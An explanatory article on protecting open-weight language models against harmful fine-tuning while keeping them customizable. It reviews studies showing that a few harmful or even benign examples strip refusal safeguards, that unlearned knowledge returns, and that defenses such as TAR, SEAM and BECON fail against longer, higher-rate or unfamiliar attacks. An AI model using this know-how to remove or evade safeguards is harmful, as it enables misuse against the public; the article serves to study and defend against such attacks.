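# Can AI Models Be Protected Against Harmful Fine-Tuning and Stay Customizable?

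## What fine-tuning changes, and what a protection must leave alone

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on new data. Hospitals, companies and laboratories use it to adapt a general language model to a particular job without the expense of training one from scratch. It can also remove a model's safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime, which developers build in to prevent harmful outputs.

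A company that keeps its model on its own servers can inspect what customers train it on. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change, cannot inspect that training or take the release back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over 3 million times a month in early 2026. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers have been looking for ways to make models resist such fine-tuning, which is difficult because useful fine-tuning relies on the same mechanisms.

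### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. Small models have a few billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

To do that, the trainer needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, called the loss. In fine-tuning, the data usually consist of prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. For each token of a wanted response, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token that the model rated at 10% adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one that it rated at 90% adds about 0.1. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole procedure as a search for the change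 Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is a standing instruction to the model, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the wanted response.

The search proceeds in small moves. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

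θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move at each step. Trainers normally compute each step from a batch of examples. An epoch is a full pass through the data, so training on ten examples in a single batch for five epochs takes five steps. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing those weights and training a small set of added ones, called a low-rank adapter.

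These formulas don't depend on what the responses are about, so the arithmetic is the same for a file of discharge summaries as for a file of phishing emails.

### What legitimate users change

Sometimes users fine-tune a model only to change the format of its output. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) extracted symptoms and vaccinations from Japanese clinic notes into fixed data fields that a surveillance system could read. Models given no worked examples often broke the format. The team trained Google's open Gemma 2 27B on 500 notes, using one graphics card. The tuned model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms, was 0.906 out of 1, against 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. The difference was not statistically significant, but the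 tuned model could run in a closed environment, without sending patient records to an outside company. The systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* lists privacy, cost and local control as common reasons for hospitals to adapt open models.

Hospitals also need models that know their field and their patients. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* found that models needed explicit fine-tuning to make predictions such as whether a patient would be readmitted. Pretraining, the first long phase of a model's training, did not produce this ability even when it included clinical text. The exception was mortality, which models already predicted well without fine-tuning. A study of South Asian health records, *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*,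 also found gains from local fine-tuning and warned against assuming that an off-the-shelf medical model will work in a new clinic.

Adding a language takes far more data. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque with 4.3 million documents, about 3.5 billion tokens. The average score on Basque benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 62.3 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 68.1 to 77.5 for the model with 70 billion.

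Fine-tuning changes a model most drastically when it trains the model for a task the original was never meant for. The *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, from vandijklab, a Yale laboratory working with Google, describes a Gemma model fine-tuned on more than 57 million human and mouse cells, each written as a list of gene names ordered by how active the genes were. In *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, Azizi and Perozzi (2025) report that the researchers then used the model to simulate the effects of over 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumor cells more visible to the immune system only when a little of the signaling protein interferon was present. Tests on living cells confirmed the prediction, with the combination raising the relevant signal by roughly 50%.

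A protection that allows fine-tuning on 500 clinic notes might therefore still block the Basque project, or the cell model, which depends on large changes to the original model.

### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Most safeguards in today's models are trained refusals. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusal becomes the likely response, but the ability to answer stays in the weights.

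*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest evidence for this. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and its rate of compliance with harmful test requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.3% to 63.6%. A hundred harmless examples cannot have taught either model how to answer harmful requests, so the ability must have been there already. The disposition to refuse was also largely intact, since ten examples of refusals brought compliance down to 0%. In a version of Llama with extra refusal training, the researchers copied the final layer's internal state from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal had outweighed compliance. They interpret these results to mean that fine-tuning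 disturbs the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, but leaves the recognition in place.

A developer can instead try to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Anyone who wants the model to have it must then find data containing it and train the model on that data for long enough. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous documents before pretraining, a method called data filtering. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Data filtering suits whole technical domains, but Casper and colleagues conclude from several such studies that it does not durably protect against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply.

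Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, aims at the same result and has mostly fallen short of it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested common methods and found that further training restored at least 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy. One way to tell whether knowledge is hidden or missing is to retrain the model on part of what it supposedly forgot and then ask about the rest, since missing knowledge could return only if it were in the new training data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used this approach and found that much of the rest came back.

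Even harmless retraining restored the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models in that study. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), however, found that a small number of samples related to the forgotten topic restored the knowledge in full, while unrelated samples did not. Harmless data can be closely related to a dangerous topic, as an ordinary virology text would be. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the standard for unlearning as a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which ideally recovers none of that knowledge from harmless fine-tuning.

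### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Qi and colleagues made the fragility of refusals widely known in 2023. They put 330 prohibited requests to each model, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share that got the worst score. Ten openly harmful training examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 through the company's fine-tuning service. The same ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50% in Llama-2-7b-Chat in five gradient steps. Another set of ten examples, with no toxic content, weakened refusals about as much.

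They also found that customers who mean no harm can make a model less safe. One epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Mixing in 500 safety examples reduced the GPT-3.5 Turbo rate to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms for this accidental loss. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other candidates, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response and that it depends on a small share of the weights.

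It is less clear how much safety models lose in ordinary fine-tuning. The training that broke Llama's refusals for Guo and colleagues also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop few customers would accept. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several datasets with low-rank adapters, choosing settings by accuracy on the task, as a customer would. Safety generally dipped in the first epoch or two and then improved. Both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they started, but a 1-billion-weight Llama became somewhat less safe.

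They also found that the safety measurements are unreliable. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training the same model on the same problems, also with adapters, weakened its safety substantially, though less than harmful data did. No single percentage from these studies reliably measures how much customization weakens safety.

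The Basque project is an example of this from outside a safety experiment. In the 8-billion-weight model, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 24% in Basque and from 4% to 16% in English, while in the larger model it fell in both languages. Sainz and colleagues used a small test. Every rate they report is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 unsafe prompts, so the rise in Basque would be four more unsafe answers. Part of that rise may also come from the model's improved Basque, because the original model often failed to understand the request and gave an incoherent but safe answer.

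Someone who loses a safeguard by accident will want to restore it, and will add refusal examples, lower the learning rate or test the model before using it. The ten examples that repaired Guo's models would help a hospital in this position, but they would not stop someone who set out to remove the refusals. That person will skip the repair and, if the first attempt fails, try another dataset or learning rate. A defense against deliberate removal has to withstand whatever such a person has the means to try. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defense can therefore only make removing them onerous.

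### The conditions for a successful defense

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) turns these demands into four conditions. It assumes an attacker who can run only a limited number of training steps, and a defender who chooses a measure of harmfulness and a maximum acceptable level.

A protection obviously has to resist harmful fine-tuning. Strong resistance means that the model's harmfulness never exceeds the acceptable level, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance means that it eventually does, but only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. If Casper and colleagues are right, only weak resistance is achievable. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of training or editing it withstands before it fails.

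Stability means the protected model, before anyone fine-tunes it, does about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one. Generalization is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's data. Resistance built with one set of toxic text has to hold against a different set, and preferably against another kind of harm, such as answers to dangerous questions.

Trainability is the condition that protects legitimate users. Let M be the original model, M* the protected one, D a harmless dataset and g a measure of performance on it. The protected model is trainable if

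g(M* after t₁ steps, D) ≈ g(M after t₂ steps, D), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. In words, it makes equal progress in a similar number of steps. Stability is no substitute for this. A model that could not learn anything new would pass every stability test, since those tests look only at what it can already do. For this reason Rosati and colleagues recommend measuring trainability on tasks that models do badly before training, and Basque or lists of gene names would serve well.

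They call trainability optional because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected against harmful training. But they expect that without trainability, people with harmless aims would be under strong pressure to undo the defense to get their work done. Legitimate users are the reason for releasing adaptable models at all, so trainability is optional only in the narrow sense that protection is possible without it.

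The question is whether anyone can build a model that meets two conditions. Making it harmful must take more training steps than an attacker can run, whatever data and methods the attacker chooses, and learning any harmless task must take at most ε more steps than the unprotected original needs. Slowing down all training will not meet both conditions. The Basque adaptation used nearly twelve times as many tokens as the attacks that the filtered models withstood, so a barrier based only on the amount of training could block that adaptation and still let attacks through.

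Some researchers believe that a released model can resist harmful training while still accepting useful training. Others argue that harmful and useful training are the same operation, so whatever blocks one will block the other. A third view is that developers should leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that there is less to protect. The remaining option is to keep the weights private and run customization through a supervised service.

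## The view that a released model can resist harmful training and still accept useful training

The effect of a gradient step depends on the training data, which is chosen by whoever fine-tunes the model, and on the starting weights, which are chosen by the developer. Researchers who think that a released model can resist harmful training and stay adaptable hope that developers can choose starting weights that make this possible.

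People who hold this view often picture the loss as a landscape. Each possible setting of the weights is a location, and the loss on some dataset is the height of the ground there, so training means walking downhill. Harmful and harmless data produce different landscapes over the same locations. There may be a location where the model already works well and harmless training leads quickly downhill, but harmful training has no slope to follow or leads somewhere useless to an attacker. Training could then succeed on harmless data and fail on harmful data, even though the arithmetic is the same for both.

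### Early versions on small models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed making a harmful task so hard to learn that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They therefore compared a protected model with one with random weights. If both need the same number of examples to learn the harmful task, the attacker gains no advantage from using the released model.

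Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates the attack in an inner loop that fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. An outer loop then adjusts the weights the inner loop started from so that the same attack would end with a higher loss on the harmful task. Further training on a desired task keeps the model useful. Meta-learning normally searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but the researchers used it to search for weights from which the model learns the harmful task slowly.

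They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small text model, using professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender after changing every pronoun to "they" or "their". The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. Even so, the protected model learned to identify gender hardly better than a random one, whatever the amount of data. An older technique, which strips the information out of the model without rehearsing an attack, made no difference once the attacker fine-tuned. Rehearsing 16 steps of an attack was enough to bring the attacker close to random performance, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

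The experiment provides less evidence about useful training. The protected model learned professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but the protection procedure had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left the problem of preserving a model's ability to learn other harmless tasks for future work.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to image models. The researchers found that an outer loop can't simply reverse the usual classification loss, because its gradient grows as the model gets worse, which makes training unstable. They replaced it with losses whose gradients shrink as performance falls. In one test, they took a classifier trained on ten simple kinds of image and tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the original classifier reached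 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protected classifier reached 15.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Protection lowered its accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

The choice of loss also determines how much the protection blocks beyond the harmful task. One of SOPHON's losses uses the labels of the forbidden task, so it can suppress the classification of faces by race, for example, and leave other uses of the same photographs open. Another uses only the images and suppresses all classification of them. A developer who can't specify the harmful task precisely would have to accept the broader block.

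### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the rehearsed-attack approach to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is mainly meant to keep a model from regaining restricted knowledge. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%.

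TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. The researchers trained the model's internal states toward fixed random vectors on text about the restricted topic, and trained the model normally on other text, which preserved its other abilities. This safeguard alone lowered the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

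The tamper-resistance training comes next, in 750 rounds. In each round, an inner loop fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals along the way, TAR measures how well the attack is going on a separate batch of hazardous text, and computes the gradient that would make it go worse. The outer loop then returns to the weights from before the attack and applies those gradients there. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimize

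λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is an average over the simulated attacks, L_TR is low when an attack has failed, L_retain is low when the model keeps its general abilities, and the two λs set the balance.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried setting L_TR to the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, as Henderson and colleagues had done. The model learned to make the attacker's loss enormous for the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, worked better. The outer loop maximized entropy throughout the simulated attack, which produced weights from which the attacker's loss stayed high.

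The retain loss combines the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's internal states on that text away from what they were before the tamper-resistance training.

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the protected models in 24 to 26 ways per topic, varying the data, learning rate and training method. Most attacks ran for 500 training steps. The researchers measured general accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the restricted topic.

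| Restricted topic | WMDP, unprotected | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General accuracy, unprotected | General accuracy, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With the best of the other methods tested, attackers raised the model's biosecurity score back to 61.3% on average, so TAR was a large improvement. Its resistance also lasted well beyond the 64 attack steps simulated during training. In repeated attacks of 1,000 steps, with the data in a different order each time, the attacker's loss stayed flat for about 500 steps and then varied from run to run.

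The protection lowered the biosecurity model's general accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, a loss that affects every user even before fine-tuning. The developer can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general accuracy was 62.5%, and the average score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

TAR's resistance depends partly on which attacks the developer simulates during training. It was less reliable against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. When one type of attack defeated an early version, the researchers added a short form of it to the training, and the score after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore repair a weakness they know about, but an attacker needs only one they missed, and nobody can repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

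TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The score for conversational ability dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This weak protection fits the evidence that refusal training leaves the ability to answer harmful requests in the weights.

A TAR model can learn something harmless without losing its protection. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the protected models on economics texts for two epochs. The biosecurity model's accuracy on high-school economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical-security model's economics accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its WMDP score fell slightly.

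This result does not show that the model is trainable in the sense that Rosati and colleagues defined, which requires a comparison with the unprotected original that Tamirisa and colleagues do not report. The original Llama might have gained the same five points, or gained them in half the steps. Some of the improvement might also be recovery, since the protection had lowered the model's accuracy across many subjects. The training was also gentle, with a learning rate a tenth of that in the biosecurity attack whose loss curve the researchers plot. An adaptation as large as the Basque project would be a much harder test.

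When TAR kept the restricted knowledge from returning, the attacks also left the model with low general accuracy. This is a further obstacle for attackers, but legitimate users may also damage their own model unless they make sure their training data contain nothing from the restricted topic. The researchers acknowledge that this could make TAR harder to use. An economics laboratory can probably exclude such data, but one that studies infectious disease might not be able to.

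### SEAM: making harmful training ruin the model

Damage to general ability was a side effect of TAR, but it is the intended effect of SEAM, the method Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) propose in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that most defenses raise the number of steps an attacker needs but leave a harmful gradient that still points in the direction the attacker wants, so a larger learning rate or more data will overcome them. SEAM tries to make following that gradient damage the model's general ability.

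Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. If an attacker takes one small step along the harmful gradient, the harmless loss L_b changes to approximately

L_b(θ − ηg_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_a · g_b)

The dot product g_a · g_b is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. If it is negative, the attacker's training step raises the loss on harmless data, so the model gets worse at the tasks those data represent. SEAM therefore adds the cosine similarity of the two gradients to its training loss. This similarity ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, so minimizing it pushes the gradients to oppose each other.

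The approximation is symmetrical, so if the gradients oppose each other, a step of harmless training should raise the harmful loss. In theory, useful customization would therefore push the model further from harmful behavior, which is an attractive feature of the approach.

Training on the similarity of two gradients normally requires the second derivatives of the loss, which take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate what they need by shifting the weights very slightly and measuring how the gradients change. The training loss has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to train the model for longer and damages it more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also proved necessary for preserving its general abilities. When the researchers left out the gradient-similarity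 term, attacks no longer harmed general performance, which confirms that this term causes the collapse.

The researchers applied SEAM to Llama-2-7B, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then attacked the model with 1,000 other harmful examples at several learning rates. A classifier rated the harmfulness of its answers, and four standard tests measured its general ability. Over 20 repetitions, the unprotected model's harmfulness score rose to 47.3% under the mildest attack and 79.5% under the most intense. The SEAM model scored 2.6% and 0.0% under the same attacks. Its general ability score fell from about 51% before any attack to 47.9% after the mildest and 26.6% after the most intense, when its answers were no longer informative.

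Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeded 10% while the general score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main series met both conditions. One in a later experiment did, though they do not mention it. In that experiment, they built the protection from seven categories of harm and attacked with the remaining seven. The mildest attack reached 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%. That harmfulness is just above the 10% threshold and far below the unprotected model's 27.1% at about the same general score, but it suggests that the trap works less well for kinds of harm the developer did not train on.

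Unlike Tamirisa and colleagues' work, the SEAM paper included the control needed to test trainability. It fine-tuned the original model and the SEAM model on the same harmless tasks and found little difference. The SEAM model did slightly worse on GSM8K and slightly better on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where it scored 43.7% and the original scored 40.4%.

They also trained the models on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with suitable answers. After this training, the SEAM model wrongly refused 8% of safe requests, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. The original model's wrong refusals fell from 24% to 14%, but it then refused only 90% of unsafe requests. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the useful training resembled harmful training and the protection survived it.

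Customers' data may also contain harmful examples by accident. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest came from Alpaca, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, and the SEAM model's general score did not fall. A customer with contaminated data would therefore still have a working model, while TAR's warning suggests that a TAR user might not.

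The same result shows that diluting harmful data with harmless data avoids the collapse that is meant to deter attackers. The attacker still gained little in this experiment, but the only remaining protection was that the model learned harmful answers more slowly. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood several attacks adapted to it. They leave open whether it would withstand an attacker who pursues one specific harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's general ability.

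Legitimate users also face a risk that these tests don't measure. The trap responds to the direction of a gradient, whatever the purpose of the person training. If a harmless dataset happens to produce a gradient close to that of the harmful examples, training on it will degrade the model too. Sentiment labels and school mathematics are unlikely to do this, but toxicology data might.

### BECON: flat ground and bad conditioning

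Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) presented a method called BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. It returns to the aim of slowing harmful training, using two properties of the harmful landscape.

The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature of the loss surface to the shallowest. A surface with a large condition number resembles a long valley with steep sides. Training must take small steps to avoid bouncing up the walls, so it moves slowly along the floor. Some defenses, such as SpecDef, rely on a large condition number alone.

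Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is not enough, since the loss can still drop quickly if the slope at the starting point is steep. They make the argument with a lower bound on how much of the harmful loss remains to be removed after t + 1 steps. For small learning rates it is

L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ (L(θ₀) − L*) − c Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖²

where L* is the lowest possible loss, ‖∇L(θᵢ)‖ is the length of the gradient at step i, and c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. A large κ keeps the first term close to the loss the attacker started with. But large gradients make the second term large, and since it is subtracted, the guarantee disappears. An effective barrier therefore needs a large condition number and small gradients together. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface and steps computed from the full dataset. Language models satisfy neither assumption,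 so the bound is a reason to try the method and not a guarantee that it works.

BECON's term for small gradients takes one trial step of length ρ along the harmful gradient and measures how much the harmful loss L_H falls. For a short step, the fall is approximately

ρ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

so training the model to make the fall small also makes the gradient small. The ground around the released weights becomes a plateau, on which an attacker has little slope to follow. BECON gives more weight to the harmful examples that respond most to the trial step.

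The other part of the method has to estimate curvature with little computation. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. It uses the squared length of the longest gradient to estimate the steepest curvature, and the squared length of the shortest to estimate the shallowest. Training then increases the first estimate and decreases the second. This partly conflicts with the plateau term, since it lengthens some harmful gradients, but the researchers gave the plateau term fifty times the weight. Training on refusals keeps the model at a safe point while the loss landscape around it changes.

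#### Learning harmless tasks

Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with the original Llama-2-7B on three harmless tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2), sorting news articles into four topics (AGNEWS) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Wang and colleagues had used the same model and tasks for SEAM, with different training settings. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning.

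| Task | Original, SEAM study | SEAM | Original, BECON study | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| AGNEWS | 90.0% | 89.7% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K | 18.8% | 17.3% | 18.2% | 16.0% |

The best figures in favor of the view come from two methods, each tested with a control. The protected model learned two tasks about as well as the original did, and a third slightly less well.

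The third task, GSM8K, may be the most informative because it comes closest to the kind of test that Rosati and colleagues recommended. Pretraining already covers most of what a language model needs to sort reviews and news articles, but Llama-2-7B does poorly at mathematics. Both protected models did worse on GSM8K than their originals. The losses are small, and Nguyen and colleagues ran their open-weight tests with a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the difference. Neither study included a task as demanding as learning a new language. Both also report accuracy at the end of training, whereas trainability is defined by the number of steps needed to reach that accuracy.

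Whether BECON lowers accuracy also depends on which model it is compared with. Its 16.0% on GSM8K is worse than the original model's 18.2%, but better than the 12.2% of a model given ordinary safety training instead. BECON may therefore not reduce accuracy for a developer who would have trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, but it slightly reduces accuracy for a customer who would otherwise have had the original model.

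BECON's effect on general ability before fine-tuning was mixed. Accuracy barely changed on MMLU and rose from 38.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. These losses are much smaller than TAR's.

#### Use in a fine-tuning service

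BECON can also protect a model whose owner keeps the weights and trains it on customers' data. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who submits 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and compared BECON with several other defenses.

Booster, an earlier method, also prepares the model before customers train it. It minimizes how much one simulated step of harmful training reduces the harmful loss, an objective very close to BECON's plateau term. Lisa works during the customer's training, alternating between the customer's data and safety data and penalizing large changes in the weights from one phase to the next. Only a provider who runs the training can use Lisa, because an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

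For Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows. The harmful score is the share of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flagged.

| Defense | SST2: harmful score / accuracy | AGNEWS: harmful score / accuracy | GSM8K: harmful score / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3% / 92.7% | 34.6% / 85.4% | 23.9% / 10.9% |
| Lisa | 22.9% / 92.5% | 20.9% / 84.5% | 5.9% / 9.2% |
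| Booster | 14.3% / 92.6% | 15.9% / 86.7% | 9.1% / 16.3% |
| BECON | 11.2% / 93.2% | 13.6% / 86.8% | 3.7% / 15.4% |

The tests also covered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B. Across nine combinations of model and task, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight and always ranked first or second in accuracy. Its advantage was largest on Gemma with the news task, where its harmful score was 4.2%, compared with 19.2% for Booster. BECON also protected models better as the share of harmful data grew. When a quarter of the GSM8K customer's examples were harmful, the score was 7.1% for BECON, 8.2% for Lisa and 13.5% for Booster. When the researchers took the harmful examples from a different collection than the one used to build the protection, BECON kept the score below 3% on all three tasks, though only a tenth of the examples were harmful.

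The two parts of the method seem to complement each other, though more on some tasks than others. On GSM8K, bad conditioning alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. On the news task, bad conditioning alone did as well as the full method.

In all these experiments, most of the customer's data were harmless and the provider chose the training settings. The experiments tested whether the barrier could stop the model from picking up harmful behavior during this training, but not whether it could withstand someone determined to teach the model that behavior.

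#### An attacker who has the weights

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the attacker the protected weights and a dataset with only harmful examples. BECON and Booster resisted short attacks but failed against longer ones.

| Epochs of harmful training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, harmful score | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 51.9% |
| BECON, harmful score | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

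TAR, designed mainly for restricted knowledge, had a harmful score of 42.6% after five epochs in the same experiment. Booster did slightly better than BECON at every attack length except the shortest, so the conditioning terms that helped in the service setting made little difference to how long an attack the model could withstand. BECON did better than Booster in five of six tests with different learning rates, but both failed sooner at higher rates. At five times the standard rate, BECON's harmful score reached 34.3% after five epochs.

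BECON also made unlearning more durable. The researchers used a standard unlearning method to remove biosecurity knowledge from another model, Zephyr-7B, and then retrained it on some of the removed material. After three epochs, its WMDP accuracy rose from 26% to 51%, but when BECON's terms were added to the unlearning, accuracy stayed at 26%. When the attacker used 60 samples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. Both attacks were small, and the protection was already weakening in the larger one.

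Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. We would expect this from their bound, because its first term shrinks with every step, however large the condition number. This is what Rosati and colleagues call weak resistance, which is useful only if attackers run out of steps before the protection fails. The simulated customers in the service experiments trained for 20 epochs. After 20 epochs of training on harmful data, an attacker had already raised the released model's harmful score to 27.5%.

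## The view that harmful and useful training are the same operation

TAR and BECON slow harmful training, but both fail against an attack that is long or unfamiliar enough. Some researchers think better methods will have the same problem, because a gradient step doesn't depend on whether its purpose is harmful or useful. If a marketing firm and a fraudster fine-tune the same model on the same persuasive emails with the same settings, they get the same weights, so any protection that stops one also stops the other.

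Harmful and useful training are certainly the same operation when their data are identical. Usually the data differ, so whether the view holds depends on how similar the data are and whether a developer can exploit the differences.

### Outputs that become harmful in use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a well-known case that harmful and useful training closely resemble each other. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about. A phishing email, for example, might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the text is that of an ordinary email, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

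They make the same argument about biology. Most questions that someone making a pathogen would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so to be certain of not helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a disinformation campaign, since the campaigner could ask for accurate news summaries and add misleading context separately.

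Their essay is about what a finished model should refuse, but the argument applies at least as strongly to training. A company can sometimes tell what a user wants from a request, but it can tell very little from a file of emails about why someone is training on it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whoever wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of an account's queries together, which is easier than judging each one alone.

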